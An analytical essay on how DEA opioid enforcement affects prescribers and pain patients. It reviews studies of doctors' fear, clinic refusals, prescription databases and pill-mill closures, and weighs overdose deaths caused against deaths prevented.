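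Brookings wants the DEA to allow reserves and to rely more on finding suspicious prescribing and orders. Relying on detection would be better targeted, but it would put more weight on the outlier methods and red flags that already catch honest doctors and pharmacies. *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* (Wosińska, September 2026) argued for moving the quotas to the FDA, whose job is to keep medicines available as well as safe. The DEA proposed its own changes in May, including new data collection from manufacturers. *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas* (Wosińska and Graham, 2026) argued that these would do little to prevent shortages. On November 10 the DEA raised the 2026 quota for hydromorphone and some stimulants (PolicyRisk, *DEA Proposes Changes to Drug Quota Applications*, 2026). Manufacturers had about seven weeks to use the increase,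 because unused quota expires at the end of the year.

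## Doctors who stop treating pain patients

Edward Rubin, a pain specialist on Long Island, told Newsday in 2023 that the DEA had contacted him several years earlier because he prescribed so many opioids. The agents investigated and told him they didn't think he was doing anything wrong, but they warned him about the quantity. He was "pretty spooked". He now typically takes opioid patients only from doctors he knows and limits their number, partly to avoid worrying about the DEA.

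Rubin's case would count as a false positive that the agency caught, but the patients he now turns away wouldn't be counted anywhere. The DEA did not answer Newsday's questions about how it decides whom to flag or whether it keeps a tally.

### What West Virginia's doctors feared

Researchers at West Virginia University interviewed 20 opioid prescribers between March and October 2020 for *The DEA would come in and destroy you*. Ten worked in primary care, three were orthopedic surgeons, and the other seven each came from a different field, including pain medicine, palliative care and dentistry.

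The researchers wanted to explain why doctors had cut opioid prescriptions that a West Virginia law did not restrict. The 2018 law limited new opioid prescriptions to between four and seven days' supply, and exempted people with cancer and anyone already on continuing opioid treatment at the start of that year. The team's earlier analysis, *Assessing the impact of a restrictive opioid prescribing law in West Virginia*, linked the law to a 22% fall in all opioid prescriptions, on top of an existing decline. But the number and length of first-time prescriptions, which the law was meant to restrict, did not change in response to it.

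The doctors cited fear as the reason and said it predated the law. They worried about losing their licenses or going to prison, and some thought pharmacists were reporting doctors who prescribed a lot. They agreed that some of the punished doctors deserved it, but they also knew of "good doctors" who were never charged and whose practices never recovered from the seized records and bad publicity. Local news reports had treated legal conduct, such as accepting only cash or taking patients' calls on a personal cell phone, as a sign of guilt. Some prescribers reportedly stopped prescribing all controlled drugs, including gabapentin, a nerve-pain drug that isn't an opioid.

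Patients moved to whichever doctors would still treat them. Some arrived with a week's medication remaining, and others had to travel to distant pain clinics. One primary care doctor described patients who came to him after a year on heroin, which they had started when their legitimate prescriptions stopped. Another obtained the federal permission then needed to prescribe buprenorphine, solely to treat people whom other doctors had forced off opioids.

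These interviews are good evidence of what doctors believe about enforcement, but weaker evidence of how many acted on that belief. When doctors described someone who had cut patients off, they usually meant "other providers". They may have been reluctant to admit abandoning patients themselves, or they may have been repeating rumors about colleagues. Most said their own prescribing had become more cautious for several reasons, including the CDC's 2016 guideline. The researchers also suggest that some of the doctors may once have overprescribed.

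The prescription data don't show whether fear of the DEA caused the fall in continuing prescriptions. Insurers' dose limits and the CDC guideline also affected long-term patients in those years, so these prescriptions would probably have fallen even without that fear.

### Callers who asked for an appointment

A more direct test is to ask clinics for an appointment. For *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids* (Lagisetty, Healy and colleagues, 2019), research assistants telephoned Michigan clinics between June and October 2018. They first called 667 randomly chosen clinics to find those accepting new patients with either Medicaid or Blue Cross Blue Shield insurance. Of the 219 that qualified, 194 completed a second call, in which the caller posed as the adult child of a woman looking for a new doctor. The caller named her insurer and asked whether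 it was all right that she took opioids for pain.

Seventy-nine clinics (41%) refused her and 81 (42%) offered an appointment. Another 33 asked for more information. Of these, 20 then said the doctor would decide about opioids after a first visit, seven said they would send her to a pain clinic, and four refused.

Only the clinics that asked for details learned that she took two or three 5-milligram oxycodone tablets a day. That is 15 to 22.5 MME, at most a quarter of the 90 MME threshold. The 79 clinics that refused outright didn't know her dose, her diagnosis or how long she had been in treatment, so they can't have been making a medical judgment about her. They had already said they were taking new patients, so a full schedule can't explain the refusals either.

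The person answering the phone may sometimes have misstated the doctors' policy. At 79 clinics, the staff didn't know whether the practice offered medication for addiction. But a real patient would have heard the same answer. The callers also didn't ask whether the clinic would see the woman for other problems while another clinician handled her opioids.

Lagisetty and colleagues do not report reasons for the refusals, but they suggest several possible ones, including pressure to prescribe less, prejudice against patients who take opioids, and a lack of support for doctors who would be willing to treat them. They also cite a survey by North Carolina's medical board in which only 13% of 2,262 practitioners said they had stopped accepting such patients. The two studies covered different states, but doctors may also be reluctant to admit refusing patients, even when their receptionists turn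 them away.

Lagisetty led a larger study in nine states the following year. According to Physician's Weekly, simulated patients called each of 452 clinics twice between May and July 2019. In one call they said their previous doctor had retired, and in the other they said the doctor had stopped prescribing opioids for unspecified reasons. Staff at 43% of clinics said their providers would not prescribe opioids in either case, and staff at 32% said their providers might in both. The remaining 25% gave different answers to the two calls and were more willing to prescribe if the doctor had retired.

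That last result is the most informative, because only the story changed. The University of Michigan's *Patients who take opioids for pain can’t get in the door* suggests that stigma plays a role, since clinics may suspect that a patient whose doctor stopped prescribing has an addiction. If so, a doctor who stops prescribing out of fear also makes it harder for those patients to find another doctor, because explaining that their last one stopped makes them look suspicious.

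### The New York arrests

Interviews and telephone calls cannot show whether enforcement caused a refusal. *Estimating the impact of prescriber arrest on county-level opioid analgesic supply* (Allen, Caniglia and colleagues, 2021) comes closer. The study used federal prosecutors' announcements of prescriber arrests in New York City and on Long Island from 2011 to 2018, excluding arrests over a patient's death. For each arrest, it compared opioid dispensing in the doctor's county in the six months before and the six months after. It measured all opioid prescriptions, high-dose prescriptions, those paid for in cash, and opioids dispensed alongside benzodiazepines, then pooled the results as if each arrest were a separate small study.

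They described this method at a 2021 workshop but gave no results, and none seem to have appeared since. Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) includes no paper by Allen on the arrests, but the list is incomplete and has nothing later than 2022.

The measures are sensible. If an arrest closes a pill mill, opioid prescriptions paid for in cash or combined with benzodiazepines should fall most, and if it frightens honest doctors, ordinary insured prescriptions should fall too. But a county total includes the arrested doctor's own prescriptions, and removing them doesn't fully solve the problem.

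Suppose a county's doctors write 1,000 opioid prescriptions a month, 100 of them by a doctor who is then arrested. Patients who account for 60 of the 100 find new doctors in the county, but the other doctors become nervous and stop 60 prescriptions for their existing patients. The other doctors' total stays at 900 a month, so the arrest appears not to have made them more cautious. Researchers would have to follow individual patients to see that some had been cut off.

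Timing is another difficulty, because an arrest usually follows a long investigation. In an economics paper on physician arrests, Mathur found that distribution of oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in Mingo County, West Virginia, fell as soon as the DEA began investigating a pill mill there in early 2009, before the raid. If the same happened in New York, part of the effect already appears in the six months before an arrest, and the comparison understates it. Six months afterwards may also be too short. *Disrupting drug markets* found that action against a single doctor cut a county's opioid dispensing by 10%, and that the decline grew over time, which is hard to explain by the loss of one doctor alone.

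The New York method at least accounts for slow trends, which matter there because opioid prescriptions on Long Island fell by nearly 35% between 2011 and 2017. Experts quoted by Newsday credited the arrests, mandatory electronic prescribing, education and a shift to other painkillers. Looking for a sudden change at the date of each arrest is a reasonable way to separate the effect of the arrests from the other causes.

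### Which patients lost their prescriptions

State prescription databases, known as PDMPs, were also supposed to change the behavior of doctors who had done nothing wrong. States introduced electronic PDMPs in different years, so Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021) could compare changes in states that had just introduced one with changes in states that had not. *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic* uses 133 million opioid claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers between 2012 and 2018.

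The databases reduced opioid prescriptions by 14% and the number of people receiving them by 13%. The daily dose and the length of each prescription stayed the same, so the decline came from doctors prescribing to fewer people.

Prescriptions fell by the largest percentage among first-time patients, meaning those with no opioid prescription in the previous six months. But most of the lost prescriptions were for long-term users, whom the researchers defined as people with at least 90 days' supply in a year. Long-term users were about 1% of the insured, and they filled about half of all opioid prescriptions and took 85% of the total dose. The table shows how both findings can be true. Long-term users' half of the prescriptions comes from the study, and the other figures are invented to add up to the study's 14%.

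| Patients | Prescriptions before | Cut | Prescriptions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term users | 500 | 15% | 75 |
| First-time patients | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Everyone else | 300 | 8% | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 14% | 139 |

A first-time patient with a sprained back usually loses little by going without an opioid, but a long-term user who loses a prescription may go into withdrawal. Balestra and colleagues found signs that some sought opioids elsewhere: people obtained more prescriptions from doctors in other states, and the number who reported ever having used heroin rose by 9%. Their preferred estimate is that one person started using heroin for every six who lost legal access to opioids. Deaths involving prescription-type opioids fell, but deaths involving heroin and fentanyl rose by about 14%, and total opioid deaths didn't change.

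A PDMP gives doctors information about their patients, but it can also expose their own prescribing to the police. The largest proportional cut in prescribing was for first-time patients, who have almost nothing on record. If doctors were responding mainly to the information, the largest cuts should have been for patients with alarming records. Something else probably contributed too, such as fear of the police, the nuisance of logging in, or a general reminder that opioids are dangerous, but the study can't show how much each mattered.

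### The dispute over the cause

Andrew Kolodny, the critic of opioid prescribing who objected to California's retroactive standards, accepts that doctors are abandoning patients and calls it a very serious issue. He told Newsday that long-term patients had become "like hot potatoes". He blames doctors' fear of legal liability for harm from opioids, not the DEA. *Cops Practicing Medicine*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes police involvement in medicine, argues that doctors deny or taper opioids because they fear arrest.

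The Michigan calls offer weak evidence for Kolodny's view. The federal government covers doctors at most federally funded community health centers against malpractice claims, but the DEA can investigate them like any other doctor. If malpractice liability drives refusals, these centers should refuse less often, and their odds of accepting the caller's mother were about three times those of other clinics. However, the sample included only 18 of these centers, and the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.1 to 8.7. The centers also exist to treat patients whom others don't, so they may accept more patients for that reason.

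Paperwork is another possible reason for the refusals. Michigan requires doctors to check the PDMP before every opioid prescription and to complete a form with the patient about the risks. Clinics with more than three practitioners had about three times the odds of accepting the caller's mother as single-practitioner clinics, perhaps because a larger staff can absorb the work. Fear could also explain this difference, since a doctor who practices alone has no colleagues to back up a decision. Refusals were about equally common whether the caller named Medicaid or Blue Cross. This is only weak evidence that insurers' paperwork isn't a cause, because both insurers may require a lot of it and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

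Doctors may also have changed their minds about opioids. Lyu, Guy and colleagues (2023) found in *State-to-State Variation in Opioid Dispensing Changes* that dispensing was already falling in the vast majority of states before the CDC's 2016 guideline and fell faster afterwards. Researchers who studied state prescribing laws attribute the national decline more to guidelines and professional norms than to the laws, according to Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors. This is compatible with a 14% effect from PDMPs, which would leave most of the 40% fall in prescriptions between 2012 and 2019, from 255 million to 153 million, to be explained by something else.

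A change in medical opinion is a good explanation for doctors writing fewer new opioid prescriptions, but a poor one for their refusing to see patients who already take opioids. The CDC never advised doctors to turn these patients away, and a doctor who thinks a patient's dose is too high has to see the patient to reduce it. The effect of the CDC guideline is also hard to separate from that of enforcement, because once California's expert readers and the Wisconsin prosecutors were using its 90 MME figure, a doctor could follow it out of conviction, fear or both.

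Sometimes the doctor's employer makes the decision. Private hospitals and physician groups have also adopted policies that drastically reduce opioid prescribing, according to *Doctors and Pain Patients Avoid Ruan in the Supreme Court*, and in many cases these policies reflect the 2016 guideline. In Oregon, a clinician named Canter told Lookout Eugene-Springfield that a medical director at Optum, a large health company, had ordered the pain team to discharge some patients without reviewing their circumstances. They included patients who had no primary care doctor in the company's medical group, which had already discharged thousands of people from primary care. Canter resigned over the change. This is one side's account, but if it is right, interviewing the patients' doctors about their fears would not reveal the cause.

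The table sets out what each kind of evidence can and can't separate.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Causes it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia interviews | Doctors name enforcement as a reason to prescribe less | Fear of enforcement and changed medical views |
| Michigan calls | Many clinics refuse before they know the dose | Enforcement, liability, paperwork, stigma and company policy |
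| Nine-state calls | A patient's story changes the answer at a quarter of clinics | The reasons a clinic is wary of a suspicious story |
| New York arrests | Whether dispensing changes when a doctor is arrested | One closed practice and caution among other doctors |
| PDMP claims | Databases reduced the number of people who get opioids | Information, paperwork and fear of the police |

The San Diego trial randomly assigned which clinicians received letters, so it could show that the letters caused the change in prescribing. No one seems to have run a similar trial on the threat of prosecution.

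### Telling a chilled prescription from one rightly avoided

A doctor who refuses to prescribe an opioid out of fear sometimes spares the patient harm. Showing that scrutiny hurt a patient therefore requires evidence that the doctor would otherwise have prescribed the opioid and that it would have helped.

A simple model shows how they fit together. Suppose a doctor expects a prescription to bring the patient a benefit *v*, after allowing for the risks, but overrates that benefit by *e*. A doctor who feels safe prescribes whenever *v* is above 0. A doctor who fears an investigation prescribes only when *v* is above some higher threshold *c*, so fear stops the prescriptions with *v* between 0 and *c*. Their true benefit is *v* − *e*, so stopping them helps the patient when *v* is below *e* and harms the patient when *v* is above *e*.

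If doctors judge opioids correctly, *e* is 0 and every prescription they withhold out of fear would have helped a patient. If *e* is at least as large as *c*, none of those prescriptions would have helped. If *c* is 3, *e* is 1 and the withheld prescriptions are spread evenly between 0 and 3, two thirds of them would have helped and one third would have done harm.

Doctors overrated opioids in the 1990s and 2000s, so scrutiny in those years probably stopped many bad prescriptions. As doctors correct this error, *e* shrinks, and the same amount of fear does more harm. Fear also harms long-term patients more than new ones, because continuing the drug spares them withdrawal, and doctors are unlikely to overrate that benefit.

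When a prescribing decision in an individual case depends on something that would concern an investigator but makes no difference to the patient, that is a good sign that fear of enforcement influenced it. For example, Rubin limits his opioid patients to a number he is comfortable with, but the next person he turns away may be in just as much pain as the last one he accepted. A practice whose patients' doses cluster just below 90 MME is suspicious for the same reason. Refusing opioids to someone who takes a sedative and has trouble breathing at night is different, because both facts raise the risk of an overdose.

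To learn whether losing an opioid prescription harms patients, researchers need to study people who lost theirs for reasons unrelated to their health. Adrienne Sabety's research, described in Stanford Health Policy's *What Happens When Patients Lose Their Long-Term Opioid Treatment?*, is based on patients whose doctors left the workforce. A doctor's departure usually has nothing to do with any one patient's condition, so this approach largely avoids a problem in the tapering studies, where doctors cut the doses of patients who were already doing badly.

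Sabety's method doesn't show why other doctors refuse to accept those patients. To find out, researchers could call the same clinics in one state every month with the same story about the same patient. After prosecutors announced an arrest, the researchers could compare how the answers changed in that county and in the others. State insurance rules, malpractice law and medical guidance would be the same in every county, so a larger rise in refusals in the county with the arrest would be strong evidence that enforcement had caused it.

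## What happens when prescribers are shut down

On November 1, 2022, DEA agents suspended the license that let David Bockoff, a pain doctor in Beverly Hills, prescribe narcotics. One of his patients was Danny Elliott, who had lived with severe pain since an electrocution accident. Danny and his wife and caretaker, Gretchen, traveled regularly from their home in Georgia so he could get pharmaceutical fentanyl. A week after the suspension, they killed themselves, according to Reason's *After a Crackdown on a Pain Clinic, a Tragic Double Suicide*.

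The short interval and the family's account make it very likely that the suspension contributed to the deaths. Whether the DEA was right to suspend Bockoff is a separate question. The agency had decided that he was prescribing inappropriately but had not charged him. An opinion piece in Reason describes his 53-year record as spotless, but it doesn't report what the agents found in his charts, and its writer also co-wrote *Cops Practicing Medicine*, the Cato Institute paper. A doctor can prescribe recklessly to some patients and well to others, so Danny Elliott may have needed the drug whether or not the suspension was justified.

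Many of Bockoff's patients had come to him after an earlier doctor shut down because of a DEA visit or cut them off for fear of one. That could explain trips like Elliott's, which would trigger nearly any distance flag.

One case can't show how often this happens. It also can't show whether closing a practice prevents other deaths, because nobody can identify the people who would have overdosed if the practice had stayed open. To estimate how many there were, researchers have to compare places where the authorities closed practices with places where they didn't.

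### Florida's pill mills

*Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi et al., 2014) reports that 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices in 2010 practiced in Florida. That year the state began requiring pain clinics to register. In February 2011 police and federal agents raided clinics across the state, and in July the legislature barred doctors from dispensing such drugs from their offices. By 2013 about 250 clinics had closed, and none of the 98 doctors was still a high-volume dispenser.

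Florida's death rate from opioid painkillers fell by 27% between 2010 and 2012, from 13.6 to 9.9 per 100,000 people. The table gives the number of deaths that the state's medical examiners attributed to each drug. One death can appear in several rows.

| Drug that caused the death | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Any drug | 3,201 | 2,666 |
| Any opioid painkiller | 2,560 | 1,892 |
| Oxycodone | 1,516 | 735 |
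| Morphine | 262 | 414 |
| Hydromorphone | 60 | 176 |
| Heroin | 48 | 108 |

Heroin deaths more than doubled, but they rose by only 60, while painkiller deaths fell by 668. The true rise in heroin deaths may have been larger, because the body turns heroin into morphine and examiners may have recorded some heroin deaths as morphine deaths. But doctors also prescribed 38% more morphine in 2012 than in 2010, which could explain some of the morphine deaths. The fall of 535 in deaths from any drug is the most reliable figure in the table because it doesn't depend on which drug an examiner named.

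Johnson and colleagues could not tell which measure caused the decline in deaths. Deaths fell steadily from 2011, with no sharp drop after any one measure. OxyContin's maker had also introduced an abuse-resistant version in late 2010. The study had no comparison state and no data on whether people with pain lost treatment.

Other researchers later compared Florida with North Carolina and estimated that Florida's painkiller death rate was 20.1% below the expected level in 2011 and 34.5% below in 2012 (Medical Xpress, 2015). Heroin deaths began to rise in both states in early 2011, but much faster in North Carolina, where the rate quadrupled by late 2012. This is good evidence that heroin was spreading anyway and that the crackdown did not cause most of Florida's increase in heroin deaths.

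Dealers carried Florida's pills into nearly every other state. If some went to North Carolina, the raids cut supply there too, and the comparison would understate how many painkiller deaths the raids prevented. It would also miss any people in North Carolina who turned to heroin because the Florida pills had stopped coming.

### The effect of one doctor

The economist Adam Soliman studied the whole country in *Disrupting drug markets*. He used about 200 DEA orders to show cause, which open revocation cases, against doctors between 2006 and 2014. He included only orders that followed an audit and ended in a final decision. For each affected county, he compared the change in dispensing and deaths after the order with the change over the same years in counties without one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between counties. He also controlled for changes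 that affected a whole state in a given year, such as a new law.

The method works only if the affected counties would otherwise have followed the same trends as the others. Soliman checked this in several ways. Counties that received an order early had not had significantly more opioids or overdoses beforehand than counties that received one late. Orders that only denied a registration application had no effect on dispensing, as expected. The fall in dispensing would remain statistically significant even if the counties would have diverged after the order anyway, by as much as their largest divergence before it.

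County dispensing fell by about 10% after one doctor was shut down. That is a large drop, but roughly 1% of prescribers accounted for nearly half of all doses. Neighboring counties did not make up for the fall. Soliman told the American Economic Association in *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (2025) that the street price of diverted pills rose by 30 to 40%, which suggests a shortage in the illegal market.

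The table gives his estimates from the appendix to *Disrupting drug markets*. Apart from the first row, the figures are deaths per 100,000 residents a year.

| Outcome | Average level | Change within a year | Change in years two and three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids dispensed, MME per person | 396 | −21 | −30 |
| Heroin overdoses | 0.64 | +0.38 | +0.39 |
| Other opioid overdoses | 11.4 | −0.44 | −0.81 |
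| Overdoses without opioids | 0.95 | −0.34 | −0.52 |
| All drug overdoses | 13.0 | −0.40 | −0.95 |
| Suicides | 5.8 | +0.43 | +0.43 |

Soliman estimates that crackdowns raised heroin overdoses by about 50%, a large percentage because heroin deaths were then rare. In a county of a million people, that means about four more heroin deaths a year, compared with eight fewer deaths from other opioids by the second and third years. He told the Association that there were two fewer prescription opioid deaths for each additional heroin death, and he put the average net benefit of a crackdown at almost $30 million per county.

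The fall in total overdose deaths is less certain than the fall in dispensing. The first-year estimate could easily be due to chance, and the later one is just short of statistical significance. More than half of the later fall comes from overdoses that involved no opioid. The doctors may have supplied sedatives too, but it would be surprising if closing an opioid practice halved those deaths. Deaths among men aged 30 to 49 also fell by about 2.5 per 100,000 residents, well over twice the fall in all overdose deaths. Either the overdose counts missed many drug deaths, or these counties were also getting healthier for other reasons.

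The suicide increases in the table are not statistically significant, but a simpler analysis that didn't adjust for changes within each state found a significant rise of 0.59. When Soliman matched each affected county with a similar one, the figure dropped to 0.19. The evidence is too weak to establish that crackdowns raise suicides or to dismiss the possibility. A rise of 0.43 would be nearly half as large as the fall in overdoses, but one can't simply be subtracted from the other, because an intentional overdose can count as both a suicide and an overdose.

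Soliman also looked at Medicare claims in three small cities where the DEA had acted against a doctor. Opioid prescriptions by the other doctors there fell sharply afterwards, which he took as a possible sign that enforcement had deterred them from prescribing. He had no comparison cities, and prescribing was falling nationally. But if the same thing happened elsewhere, some of the 10% drop came from doctors whom nobody had accused, and their patients were not necessarily misusing anything.

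### Donahoe's 540 enforcement actions

Donahoe's working paper, *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis*, covers a broader set of cases. He collected every publicly reported federal action from 2006 to 2014 that shut down an opioid supplier, including arrests. His list has 401 prescribers, 125 pharmacists or pharmacies, and 14 wholesalers' warehouses. He dated each action from the first event the supplier would have known about, typically a search warrant, because suppliers cut back sharply at that point even if they stayed open for months.

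Donahoe's method relies on where the DEA placed its squads for diversion cases. The agency expanded from five squads in 2009 to 40 in 2011 and put them mostly in large cities, where it already had offices. Enforcement therefore depended more on how close a county was to a squad than on how much the county needed it. Parts of Appalachia with the worst problems had very little enforcement, and nearly half of all counties had none. Donahoe found no relation between a county's earlier death rate and the enforcement that followed, so he could treat the differences in enforcement almost as if they were random.

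Donahoe estimated that the 540 actions removed 4% of the nation's opioid supply and prevented 5,948 overdose deaths, or about 11 per action. That is one death prevented for every 164,000 doses of 50 MME removed, enough to supply about 450 people for a year at one dose a day. More enforcement was associated with fewer deaths at about the same rate in Florida as elsewhere, so he argues that other states would have benefited from having as many closures as Florida.

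Donahoe found no increase in heroin deaths, but his main estimate isn't precise enough to contradict Soliman's. It only rules out an increase more than 54% as large as the fall in prescription opioid deaths, and Soliman's ratio of one heroin death to two prescription opioid deaths is 50%. Donahoe's estimate for the 100 largest shocks to a county's supply is much more precise and rules out anything above 8%. But all 100 came from warehouse closures, and most were at the end of 2007, before heroin had spread to much of the country. People whose pharmacy runs short may also react differently from people whose doctor has been arrested.

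Donahoe also reports that after warehouses were closed, ordinary pharmacies found another wholesaler, while the riskiest 10% could not and lost nearly all of the supply. But he measured risk with a model trained to predict which pharmacies the DEA would shut down. This is a form of label bias, because a pharmacy counts as risky if it resembles those the agency chose. A pharmacy that served many cancer patients might therefore be counted as risky.

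### Where the pills go after a pharmacy closes

The two economists disagree most clearly about pharmacies. Soliman found that supply fell in the county but rose a little farther away, which canceled the gain. Donahoe found no replacement at all. He expressed this as a pass-through rate:

pass-through = (*d* + *o*) / *d*

The rate is (*d* + *o*)/*d*, where *d* is the change in supply at the closed pharmacy and *o* is the change at the other pharmacies in the county. If the others replace all of the lost supply, the rate is 0%. If their supply doesn't change, it is 100%. Donahoe estimated *d* at −3,200 doses and *o* at −1,500, which gives a rate of about 146%. The other pharmacies apparently cut back too, perhaps from fear, but the confidence interval of 93% to 198% includes 100%, so they may not have reacted at all.

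Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the areas they covered. Suppose a closed pharmacy had sold 100,000 tablets a month, and its customers now get 80,000 a month from a pharmacy 40 miles away in the next county. A study of the first county alone would find complete pass-through, a drop of 100,000 tablets a month, although total supply fell by only 20,000.

Donahoe tested for this by repeating his analysis with commuting zones, which are groups of counties that people travel between for work. The estimates hardly changed. However, these zones cross state lines, so he had to drop his adjustment for changes within each state. Dropping that adjustment in his county analysis raised the pass-through rate for pharmacies from 146% to 185%, so dropping it in the commuting-zone analysis may have hidden some displacement. Commuting zones are also too small to cover all the customers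 of a pharmacy like Sav-Rite in West Virginia, some of whom came from hundreds of miles away.

Soliman reports that in the year after a closure, dispensing fell by 77% at the pharmacies the DEA had acted against and rose by 110% at pharmacies that had newly become suspicious. The rise is weak evidence because he calls a pharmacy suspicious when its monthly volume exceeds twice its average over the previous year, and any group chosen that way will show a large rise. His comparison of pharmacies at different distances from the closed one, up to 100 miles, is more convincing.

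Soliman and Donahoe also studied different closures. Soliman counted about 45 formal orders against pharmacies, while Donahoe's 125 cases include many that began with a raid. A raid makes the news at once and may scare neighboring pharmacists more than a letter that starts a legal proceeding.

Donahoe's theory suggests that supply should return when another pharmacy nearby is as lenient as the one that closed. He assumes that each pharmacist fills prescriptions up to some level of risk and refuses the rest. On a risk scale from 0 to 100, the most lenient pharmacy in a town might fill everything up to 90 and the next most lenient everything up to 60. Closing the first eliminates the prescriptions between 60 and 90, while customers below 60 change pharmacies. If another pharmacy within driving distance also fills up to 90, closing the first eliminates almost nothing. Results can therefore differ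 from place to place, and a national average hides this.

*Anatomy of Opioid Diversion* (2025), which studies pharmacies removed during the DEA's campaign, fits this account. Medical users switched to local competitors, but people who misused opioids could not. Some of them probably traveled farther, which would explain the rise that Soliman found at a distance. Patients with pain are less likely to be able to travel far, but most of them could apparently switch to a pharmacy nearby.

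Doctors may be harder to replace than pharmacies. A former DEA official described overprescribing doctors to Soliman as "lone wolves" and pharmacists as part of larger criminal networks, although Soliman couldn't test this. His death figures also differ between the two. After action against a pharmacy, he found no detectable change in total overdose deaths, but heroin deaths rose by 1.1 per 100,000, about three times as much as after action against a doctor. His estimates suggest that closing a pharmacy moved the trade and made it more dangerous.

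### Patients whose doctor left

Both economists counted pills and deaths by county, so neither could follow the patients of a closed practice. The closest study of patients looked at doctors who left for reasons other than being shut down. *Clinical and healthcare use outcomes after cessation of long term opioid treatment* (Sabety, Neprash and colleagues, 2024) followed 48,079 Medicare patients on long-term opioid therapy whose prescriber stopped seeing patients, and the same number of similar patients whose prescriber stayed.

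The doctors' departures rarely had anything to do with a patient's condition, so the study avoids the main bias of the tapering research.

The number of patients per 10,000 who stopped long-term treatment rose from 132 in the quarter before the doctor left to 229 in the quarter after, compared with a change from 97 to 100 among the comparison patients. After adjustment, losing the doctor raised the rate by 1.22 percentage points. In that first quarter, suicide attempts rose by 0.05 points, or one more for every 2,000 patients, and cases of opioid or alcohol withdrawal rose by 0.14 points. Hospital and emergency visits also increased. These differences faded within one or two quarters. Over the whole year, mental health crises rose by 0.39 points, but overdoses did not rise (the estimated change was −0.12 points, with a confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.18).

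Sabety told Stanford Health Policy that stopping long-term opioids is "far less harmful than previously thought". Her data support a narrower claim, because nearly 98% of the patients who lost their doctor did not stop in the next quarter. Only about 590 of the 48,079 stopped in that quarter because their doctor had left, but the study's averages cover all 48,079. The top of the confidence interval for overdoses, a rise of 0.18 percentage points, would mean about 87 more people overdosing in a year. If departures caused twice as many patients to stop over the full year as in the first quarter, and all 87 were among them, that would be an extra overdose for about 7% of those who stopped. The study therefore rules out a large rise in overdoses among patients who lose a doctor, but not among the few who stop opioids as a result.

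The increase in suicide attempts also seems too large to come only from the 590 patients who stopped getting opioids. It was 0.05 percentage points, or about 24 people. If all of them were among the 590, one in every 25 patients who stopped would have attempted suicide within three months. Patients who kept getting opioids were probably harmed too, perhaps by a gap of a few weeks in their prescriptions or a lower dose from a cautious new doctor.

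A retirement also disrupts care much less than a raid. A doctor who retires can warn patients, refer them elsewhere and hand over their records. After a raid, patients may learn that the practice has closed only when they arrive for an appointment, and agents may have taken the charts a new doctor would want. Some clinics in the nine-state telephone study were also more willing to prescribe for a retired doctor's patients. A raid also sends many patients looking for care at once. A specialist interviewed for *The DEA would come in and destroy you* said that each raid or arrest brought "several hundred referrals".

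Sabety's patients also differ from those in the enforcement studies. She studied people on Medicare, who are mostly over 65 or disabled, and left out cancer patients. Soliman found few of his sanctioned doctors in Medicare's claims, which suggests that they rarely treated Medicare patients. Sabety's results therefore have little bearing on a pill mill's customers. They are more relevant to a patient like Danny Elliott, but they probably understate the danger to him.

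### How both can be right

Shutting down a prescriber prevents some deaths, because people who would have started misusing that doctor's pills never do, and causes others, because people who already depend on the pills lose their supply. The harm begins at once, while the benefit grows each year as more people avoid starting.

In an invented example, a clinic has 400 dependent customers and makes another 100 people dependent each year, and 1% of dependent customers die of an overdose annually. If the clinic closes, the existing customers' risk rises to 1.5% and stays there, but the people it would have made dependent never become so.

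| Year after closure | Extra deaths among existing customers | Deaths avoided among people who never started | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The closure causes one more death than it prevents in the first year. By the end of the third year it has prevented as many deaths as it has caused, and after that it saves lives. Soliman found a similar pattern. Heroin deaths rose at once and stayed up, and the fall in other overdoses roughly doubled by the second and third years. Researchers would conclude that closures kill people if they followed only existing patients, but that closures save lives if they counted deaths in the county for long enough.

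The county figures can also miss some of the harm. Death statistics normally count people where they lived, so the Elliotts' deaths would be counted in a county in Georgia, where the DEA had not closed anything. In a study like Soliman's, their deaths would have raised the rate in the comparison group and made the crackdown look slightly better. The same applies to the death of any patient who traveled a long way, and patients with the fewest alternatives tend to travel farthest.

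Death counts also leave out pain and withdrawal. Two policies could prevent the same number of overdoses while one left hundreds of people unable to work or sleep, and the difference would not appear in either economist's data.

### Why 2014 may be a poor guide to 2026

Both economists' data end in 2014, when illegal fentanyl had only begun to spread. Someone who lost a prescription in 2010 and then bought opioids illegally usually got heroin or diverted pills rather than fentanyl.

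If fentanyl raises the existing customers' risk to 4% in the example, the closure causes 12 extra deaths a year. It doesn't prevent more deaths per year than it causes until year 13, and the total prevented takes 23 years to match the total caused. Fentanyl also makes preventing new dependence more valuable, because some of the new customers would have ended up buying it. If their yearly risk were 2%, the closure would start preventing more deaths per year than it causes in year seven. Either way, the balance is much worse than in the earlier period.

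There are probably fewer new customers now as well. The number of Americans on long-term opioid therapy fell from 5.6 million in 2015 to 4.2 million in 2023, according to HealthDay's *2015 to 2023 saw drop in US patients prescribed long term opioids* (2026). Doctors start far fewer people on opioids than they did in 2010, so a practice that the DEA closes now is likely to have more long-standing patients and fewer new ones, which makes closing it less beneficial and more harmful. Closing a true pill mill, however, probably still saves lives.

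*Drop in opioid overdose deaths nears 50% since 2023* (News From The States, 2026) attributes part of the fall in opioid deaths since mid-2023 to weaker street fentanyl. The Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses* describes a study in *Science* that names the reduced supply as a primary factor and notes a similar fall in Canada. Losing a prescription may therefore be less deadly now than in 2022, when Bockoff's patients lost theirs. Almost any crackdown since mid-2023 will also appear to have worked if its defenders only compare deaths before and after it.

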